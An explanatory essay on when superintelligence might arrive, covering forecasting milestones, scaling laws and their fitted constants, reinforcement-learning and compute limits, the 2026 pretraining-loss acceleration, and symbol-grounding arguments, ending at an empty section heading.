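# When superintelligence might arrive, and whether scaled language models can get there without real-world training

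## What is being forecast and what is in dispute

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, and researchers' estimates of when one will arrive differ by decades. They also disagree about what kind of system could become superintelligent. The most capable AI systems today are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then train further to answer, reason and act. Some researchers expect larger versions of these models to reach superintelligence, or at least to become good enough at AI research to invent the next kind of system. Others think a machine must also learn from the physical world, or from its own working experience, before it can match a person at every cognitive task.

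### How developers make a language model

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine the result, and before training those numbers are random. *Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage. Developers run an enormous body of recorded data through the network, much of it text from the internet and from books, and now usually images too. At each position in a text the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and shifts the weights slightly, so that the right token would have scored higher. Researchers measure how badly the network still predicts with the *loss*, an average over N tokens of text that it has not met before:

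$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it. If a model assigned every correct token a probability of one in eight, the loss would be ln 8, about 2.08. Perplexity, the other common measure, is $e^L$. In this example it is 8, which corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

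Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining, a simple process, creates the intelligence that most other techniques in modern AI only harness.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes an erratic assistant. Developers refine it by training it on examples of good answers and by *reinforcement learning* (RL), a form of trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. In one form of RL, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. In another, more important to this dispute, the model earns reward when a program confirms that it has succeeded at a task, such as solving a maths problem with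 a known answer or writing code that passes a set of tests. The news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 survey of the dispute, credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The method is harder to apply to open-ended work, where no program can mark the answer and it may be unclear which action deserved the reward.

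More gains come when people use the finished model. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which takes extra computation. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it meets a grinder, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave an explanation to match. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and chose coffee beans. Developers also connect models to software that passes their commands to a web browser, code editor or file system and returns the results. A model that works towards a goal in this loop is called an *agent*.

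A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed once it is in use. An agent can keep notes in files, and developers can later retrain the model on newer data, but making a mistake on one job does not by itself change the weights used for the next. The missing ability, lasting improvement from experience after release, is usually called *continual learning*.

### The milestones

Forecasters attach their dates to different events, a problem the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summed up in November 2026 as "Time until what?" The vaguest of these events is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people across nearly all cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, applies the term to systems that do most economically valuable work at or above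 human level. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a standing panel of forecasters, uses a much more demanding definition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly stopped using the term. Its papers, beginning with *AI Futures Model* (2025), define narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) restate these milestones in plainer terms.

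| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. |
| AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's version | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. |
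| Superintelligence, in the AI Futures Project's version | At virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional. |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. |

The first four rows run from easier to harder, though the order of the Superhuman AI Researcher and AGI is less certain. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs everything an Automated Coder has, plus what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. AGI needs breadth instead, and a system could conceivably beat a very good professional in every office job while falling short of the best AI researcher alive. The AI Futures Project puts the researcher earlier because, in its model, automated research produces the broader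 system. It also has a stricter substitute for AGI, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

HLMI does not fit on this ladder because it includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, so a superintelligence without a capable robot body would not qualify. The term comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the survey, also shows how much wording can matter. The median answer was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to economic deployment, which takes longer than invention. That can explain only part of the gap, because the AI Futures Project describes the later date as when all occupations become *automatable*, and HLMI, which can do every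 task better and more cheaply than human workers, would seem to meet that condition already.

### How to read an arrival date

A forecast is a spread of probability over many years, and a single date is one point picked out of it. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of some milestone (the figures are invented):

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
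|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 9% | 15% |
| 2029 | 10% | 25% |
| 2030 | 8% | 33% |
| 2031 | 7% | 40% |
| 2032 | 6% | 46% |
| 2033 | 5% | 51% |
| 2034–2040 | 19% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2060, or never | 15% | |

The most likely single year is 2029, but the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance, is in late 2033. The 10 percent date is in 2028. A headline could accurately report any of these three dates from the same forecast. The median is well after the most likely year because the event could happen decades after 2029 but only a few years before it. Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave an Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50 percent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2085.

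Confusing these numbers can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they have changed them little or not at all. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its predictions by years. The team replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles had compared the year it once considered most likely with the output of a new model run with median settings. Its members' forecasts had moved later, but by less than that comparison implied. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI, for instance, had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

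Many forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Some of its members had been assuming this all along, while the group's published notes implied the opposite. The condition separates a technical question from a political one, and it can change a forecast date considerably. If the invented table above assumes no slowdown, and the forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of a halt that lasts past 2040, the overall chance of arrival by the end of 2033 drops from 51 to about 41 percent and the median moves to 2038, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. Another reason for the condition is that Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for a pause. If governments listened, an unconditional forecast would turn out wrong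 because it had persuaded them to act.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different condition. Its panel members date AGI on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert puts the chance of such agreement at 80 percent, so a date that also accounted for the 20 percent chance that this won't happen would be later.

### What "scaling is enough" can mean

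Scaling means improving models by using more computation, parameters and data. The narrowest claim for scaling is that larger pretraining alone, in which a bigger network learns to predict more text, will be enough to reach superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects at least this claim when he says that scaling LLMs will not by itself produce human-level AI. Larger pretraining also does a poor job of explaining how models improved for several years. Using OpenAI's figures, Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. But on the same data, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration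 in pretraining loss* that the loss fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than before.

A broader claim is that scaling up *the whole present recipe* will lead to AGI or superintelligence. That includes pretraining, RL on longer and more varied tasks, more computation at the time of use, and better tools. Under this claim, progress may still take steady engineering, but it won't need a fundamentally new idea. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says the field has now entered another age of research.

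Even if big ideas are missing, scaling might still deliver them by producing *automated researchers*. Kokotajlo made this argument in December 2025. He granted that continual learning and the ability to learn from little data might be real gaps. But he thought that much larger versions of current systems, trained on many more and much longer tasks, could plausibly automate all or nearly all AI research without closing either gap, and that new paradigms would soon follow. This is a lower bar than AGI, since the models need to master only one field, and its work is done almost entirely on computers. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who leads Convergent Research, accepts the logic, but in an interview with Transformer he predicted that stepping outside their own paradigm would be too hard for LLMs any time soon.

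### What "real-world training is needed" can mean

Some critics argue that text captures too little of the world, and that a machine needs *sensory data* such as video, sound or touch to form a good *world model*, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change. Half of LeCun's programme is based on this argument. His proposed systems observe the world and predict its next state in an abstract form, leaving out details such as the exact value of each pixel.

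The other half rests on the idea that a system should act in the physical world, observe the consequences and learn from them. Driving is the standard example. Transformer's writer learned to drive with about 50 hours of supervised practice, while no LLM can drive a car after training on the world's books about driving. This comparison helps the critics less than it seems to, because Waymo's driving software still makes odd mistakes after more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Real-world experience evidently does not give a system a person's ability to learn from a few dozen hours of practice, which may be a separate problem.

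*Learning on the job* does not require a body. The complaint is that an LLM's weights are fixed, so it cannot accumulate the kind of lessons that make a new employee useful after six months. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, goes further and wants systems to acquire their intelligence from their own experience, without imitating human data. His best-known evidence is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned chess without examples of human games or a physical board.

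### Where the claims collide

Many of these positions are compatible. Superintelligence might need sensory data and still come from the enlarged recipe, or even from larger pretraining alone, because developers can train a network to predict video as well as text. HLMI may require physical action even if an Automated Coder does not. A person can also believe both that superintelligence requires learning on the job and that scaled LLMs will bring it about, if automated researchers work out how. Transformer's article says the whole dispute may be a "false dichotomy" for this reason.

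The two positions conflict if AI research itself requires the ability that LLMs lack. Good researchers spend months on a problem and gain better judgement from their failed experiments. If only continual learning can reproduce that, LLMs with fixed weights will stall before they can do the research that was supposed to produce continual learning. Kokotajlo replies that substitutes may be good enough: huge files of notes, frequent updates to the weights, and lessons pooled from every deployed copy of a model.

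In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. That spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had forecast AGI in 2050. TED-AI requires at least as much skill as AGI as the panel defined it, so the choice of milestone cannot explain why informed people differ by more than twenty years.

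## Scaling laws and the case that scaling is enough

When developers give a language model more parameters, text and computation, its loss falls along a curve smooth enough to extrapolate. Researchers call the fitted curve a scaling law. The case that scaling is enough to reach superintelligence rests on this trend and on a second claim, that a model can't keep lowering its loss without learning to reason. The evidence for the second claim is much less clear.

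### Loss as a function of size and data

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a series of models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. Loss followed a power law in parameters, data and computation, as long as the other two were not limiting the model. In a power law, every tenfold increase in the input changes the result by the same percentage. The exponent for parameters was 0.076, so a network ten times larger had about 16 percent less loss. Some of the trends held over a ten-million-fold range. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, made little difference.

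The team advised developers to use most of any extra computation to train larger networks. With ten times the computation, a developer following this advice would make the network about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted one formula to the results:

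$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

L is the expected loss on unseen text, N is now the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor cannot know for certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having a finite network, and the third is the penalty for having finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these penalties, and a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

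Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, since each parameter requires about six operations per token. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can therefore increase N only by reducing D. Hoffmann's team concluded that the two should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and tested this by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, N^a is about 4,870 and D^b about 2,520, so the penalties are 406.4/4,870 = 0.083 and 410.7/2,520 = 0.163. The table continues the calculation, with each tenfold increase in computation split equally between parameters and tokens.

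| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.17 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.12 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.09 |

Every tenfold increase in computation removes about 29 percent of the remaining loss above the floor, so the absolute gains shrink, from 0.07 to 0.05 to 0.04. If the industry multiplied its computation by the same factor every year and changed nothing else, loss would fall by a little less each year.

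Chinchilla's results supported the advice. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same amount of computation to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula puts its loss 0.30 above the floor. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, and it scored over 67 percent on a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60 percent.

The constants turned out to be wrong. For *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Borgeaud traced the fault to a fitting routine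 that had stopped too early. The new constants barely change Chinchilla's predicted loss, from 1.94 to 1.97, but they put it only 0.16 above the floor, and ten times the computation would reduce that gap to 0.10. Although the two fits give similar predictions for existing models, the new one leaves about a third less room for improvement.

### From lower loss to general ability

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical half of the argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and in each field they lost to simpler methods that made better use of cheap computation. These methods included deep search in chess and learning from data in speech and vision. Sutton advised backing general methods that keep improving as computers do. The essay does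 not name text prediction as one of them, and Sutton now thinks LLMs are a poor example of the lesson.

The other half came from the writer Gwern Branwen, whose 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* responded to GPT-3. A network learning to predict text first picks up the easy regularities, such as letter frequencies, common words and grammar. Its remaining errors are then in places where a good prediction depends on knowing a fact, keeping track of a character or following an argument. Training keeps reducing the loss, so eventually the easiest way to improve is to learn those things too. Branwen's strong version of the hypothesis is that ever larger networks of a suitable general design will do this without any further invention. Ilya Sutskever has illustrated the point with a detective novel, in which a model must understand the plot to predict the name that follows when the detective identifies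 the murderer.

The illustration also shows that a small drop in loss can reflect a very large gain in ability or no gain that anyone cares about, and the scaling formula doesn't show which. A novel has perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, and the murderer's name is one of them. If one token in a thousand requires real reasoning, and the probability a model gives the right answer on those tokens rises from one in eight to one, its average loss falls by only ln 8 / 1,000, or about 0.002. Another model could get the same improvement by memorising place names.

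Developers can predict a model's loss very well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Specific abilities are harder to predict, partly because errors compound over the steps of a task. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 60 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 90 percent of the time. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete the task. A forecaster who knew the future loss exactly would still have to guess how many steps matter and whether the model can catch its own errors.

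Pachocki gives the best available record of which abilities appeared at which loss. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written-out reasoning productively. Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems that OpenAI's researchers had been posing for more than a year. He grants that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. Mowshowitz questions the link even in hindsight, because nearly everything about the models was improving over the same years, so falling loss would correlate with better mathematics whether or not one caused the other.

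A model's perplexity can even get much worse without the model becoming less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that people write.

*AI scaling myths*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that scaling laws predict only loss. No law governs when new abilities appear, so past surprises don't guarantee future ones. The essay also saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. The first point is right, and OpenAI's chief scientist has now more or less conceded it. But the second doesn't follow from it, because if nobody can predict which abilities will come with a lower loss, nobody can rule any out.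 The mathematical results of 2026, for example, were not predicted by any scaling law.

### Scaling after 2024

In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected reports by Bloomberg and The Information that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all disappointed with recent large models. The consultancy SemiAnalysis gave a different account of one of them, Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus. It reported that the model had improved about as much as its size would suggest, and that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for a smaller model that cost much less to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Sonnet, so if it could move most of the larger model's ability into the smaller one, it had little reason to sell the larger.

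Meanwhile OpenAI had found two other ways to improve models with more computation. Its o1 model, released in September 2024, learned through RL to write out long chains of reasoning. Its accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used for RL, and also with that of the computation used while answering. GPT-4o, without this training, solved 12 percent of the problems. The full o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each, and 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

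Pretraining loss does not register any of this. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed the point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he released his own company's loss curve. He compared several models' losses with their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

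| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the gain. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but gained only 10 points. Scores also rose across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140, though their losses were nearly identical.

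The table leaves open how much pretraining still matters, because GPT-4.5 never received o3's reasoning training. Nobody knows from these four rows what a better base model and better RL would have done together. RL also depends on the base model, since a model that never produces a right answer never gets rewarded for one. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the contributions using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good bases, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. This means roughly half of the progress happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

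Overall progress sped up around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast. That is some months before o1 came out, so the timing matches only roughly. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures showed no acceleration. That measure was a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles in which the model gets five tries to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers had not been concentrating their RL on that sort of task, which may be why progress on it did not speed up. If so, gains from RL carry over to other tasks less than gains from pretraining were supposed to.

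### The price of more reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this second kind of scaling would soon become unaffordable. On OpenAI's charts for o1, raising the mathematics score from about 20 to 80 percent took roughly 100 times more computation at the time of use, or about 10,000 times more computation in RL training, which is twice as many powers of ten. Ord combined this with earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in computation at the time of use improves a model about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which was roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Doubling the powers of ten in a thousand gives a million, so he concluded that one generation's worth of improvement would take a millionfold increase in RL training.

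Companies could afford the first millionfold increase in RL because it began as a tiny part of training costs. By mid-2025, xAI was using about as much computation on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Ord argued that from that point, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total cost of training by nearly as much, which nobody could afford.

Ord's calculation is a fair reading of the charts, but they show only one family of models taking one kind of exam, with the same training method throughout. RL methods have been changing quickly, and more varied tasks, better marking and a stronger base model can all produce improvement that the original slope leaves out. Larsen and his co-authors, writing fourteen months after Ord's essay, think it plausible that companies could reach a Superhuman AI Researcher fairly efficiently from today's pretrained models, using further training alone.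 This is a judgement that no measurement settles, but progress has continued since Ord wrote.

### Text, chips and power

Pretraining is also limited by the supply of text. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In a talk in December 2024, Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI, since there is only one internet, and said that pretraining as the field knew it would end.

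By Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, developers would reach that limit with a network of 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, more than a thousand times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Developers can also reuse text, which loses little value over about the first four passes, and they can add video, images and text written by other models. But they often train smaller networks on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, which uses up text sooner. Epoch's window has now begun, and in the same year the loss on OpenAI's test set fell faster than ever.

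Chips were the first input to scaling that ran short. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, explains that each numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the computation of the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at around 10²⁷ operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size needed at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many to serve customers. GPT-5 in fact used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. To keep releasing a model 100 times larger every two years, a company would have to multiply its capacity by ten each year, which Josh You called unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, but capacity would still have to grow nearly fivefold each year.

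Electricity is the next limit. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that power and chip production would be the tightest constraints, but would still allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They assumed that someone would be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars this would require.

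Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to scarce data and to market pressure for smaller models, and for about a year they seemed right about both. The people Transformer interviewed expected a temporary pause, after which new data centres would allow pretraining to grow again.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's figures show it improving again. Pachocki's November 2026 article reports the loss of 13 models on the same collection of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at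 the old one.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka took the data as confirmation of what he already believed. The evidence that pre-training has not plateaued is good, with a few reservations. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The new one makes longer tokens, which are harder to guess, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, its models improved more in 2023 and 2024 than the graph shows. That would exaggerate the break but would not explain the fall that followed. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same code with the same tokenizer, close to the base of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's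 models had merely seen the test material in training.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. Hoffmann's formula gives a gradual slowdown when the recipe is fixed and computation grows steadily, as in the table above. A sevenfold speed-up means that computation jumped, the recipe improved, or the training data came to resemble the test more closely. Pachocki attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

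A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, its president Greg Brockman described a new model as the product of two years of research coming together. On gw's account, the company fixed its problems, applied all its saved-up improvements at once, and had plenty of spare computing power to use on them in several quick steps. The longer record fits this reasonably well. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were roughly a year apart, and by another 0.15 over the next three and a half years, including the recent sprint, so average progress since GPT-4 has been slower than it was before. If gw is right, the recent fast progress will slow once the backlog is gone, though it may not if AI is now doing a growing share of the design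 work.

OpenAI has published the losses but not the computation behind them, so outsiders can't properly separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods. Even a rough estimate is unreliable because the floor is unknown, and Pachocki does not claim to know where it is. If each tenfold increase in computation removes 29 percent of the loss above the floor, as in Hoffmann's original fit, and the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, then about a sevenfold increase in computation could by itself explain the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. With a floor of 0.5, it would take about 21 times as much computation. With a floor of 0.7, it would take over 4,000 times as much, so better methods must account for most of the fall.

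Anthropic's models are one sign that methods matter a great deal. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's account of Kaplan's article. That limit is about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, but these models are much more capable. The largest Claude models may be among the exceptions. The independent evaluator METR also ruled out more computing power as the reason for Anthropic's recent speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

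The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because many improvements are only worthwhile in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a design that activates only part of the network at a time makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company that adopts this design and builds the larger model gets a benefit that neither change would produce alone. The constants in Hoffmann's formula also depend on the model's design and training data, and researchers lower the curve whenever they find a better design or dataset.

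So the 2026 figures are strong evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains. They are much weaker evidence that developers need only buy more chips, since OpenAI itself says years of research went into the result. They fit best with the broader claim for scaling, which allows for steady engineering.

### Three views on whether the recipe is complete

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to saying that current methods lack nothing important. In a 2017 internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs: computation, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep driving improvement. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still held this view, and that he saw RL following the same pattern as pretraining,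 with performance climbing steadily as training grew. His company's value depends on his being right, which is a reason to check his view against the scaling curves. So far, they have mostly supported him.

Demis Hassabis is more divided. He wants to push scaling as far as it will go, because he expects it to be at least a key component of AGI and possibly the whole of it. But he also gives even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, by which he means advances on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 network design on which LLMs run. He usually mentions gaps in continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. A model that can win a mathematics medal, for example, may still fail at something elementary. He has said that DeepMind divides its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas.

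Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do. His example is a coding model that fixes one bug and introduces a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but has a less impressive career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours and had a feel for the subject. RL aimed at benchmark-like tasks produces models like the first student. He said a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. He expected that in 5 to 20 years there would be a system that learns as well as a person and could then become superhuman.

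The year since then has gone better for scaling than he seemed to expect. OpenAI's models reached a lower loss and began to settle famous open problems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the recipe was nearly exhausted. But his complaint was about how much practice a model needs to become good at something, and neither the loss nor the solved problems measure that. If Larsen and his co-authors are right about today's pretrained models, his complaint would matter less, because automated researchers could then look for the missing principle themselves. It is uncertain whether RL can turn those models into such researchers, because a program can't easily grade research taste.

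## Arguments that intelligence requires the physical world

Some critics of scaling argue that because words refer to things outside the text, a model trained only on text lacks something that neither more text nor a larger model can supply. The best-known versions of this argument date from around 1990, when most AI programs followed hand-written rules, and researchers have since adapted them to LLMs. These versions lead to different conclusions, only some of which bear on when superintelligence will arrive.

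### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains one unknown symbol with other unknown symbols, so the learner never discovers what any of them means. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts from little more than this, but they already spoke a language and knew the world the texts described.

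The argument is that a program that only manipulates symbols can explain each symbol only through other symbols, so it never arrives at a meaning. Nothing in the program would then mean anything to the program itself, and its output, like a book, would have meaning only because readers supply it. The missing connection between a symbol and the thing it is about is called grounding. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded for this reason.

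The best reply comes from Harnad's own paper. He was criticising "symbol systems", which follow explicit rules and build expressions from separable parts. He held that neural networks do not fit that definition, and proposed them as part of the solution. A network would learn to detect the visual features that distinguish a horse from a mule, and the word "horse" would be attached to that detector. Once a basic set of words was connected to the senses in this way, other words could be learned from descriptions. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

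*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also stresses that Harnad's argument was aimed only at symbolic AI. LLMs may still have the problem, however. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several researchers think it extends to other kinds of internal representation, and a network trained only on text has nothing that connects the word "horse" to the sight of one. But if grounding a basic set of words is enough, the problem is fairly easy to fix. Most leading models now train on images as well as text, which could give them that basic set, and the argument doesn't require a body.

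### Robots first

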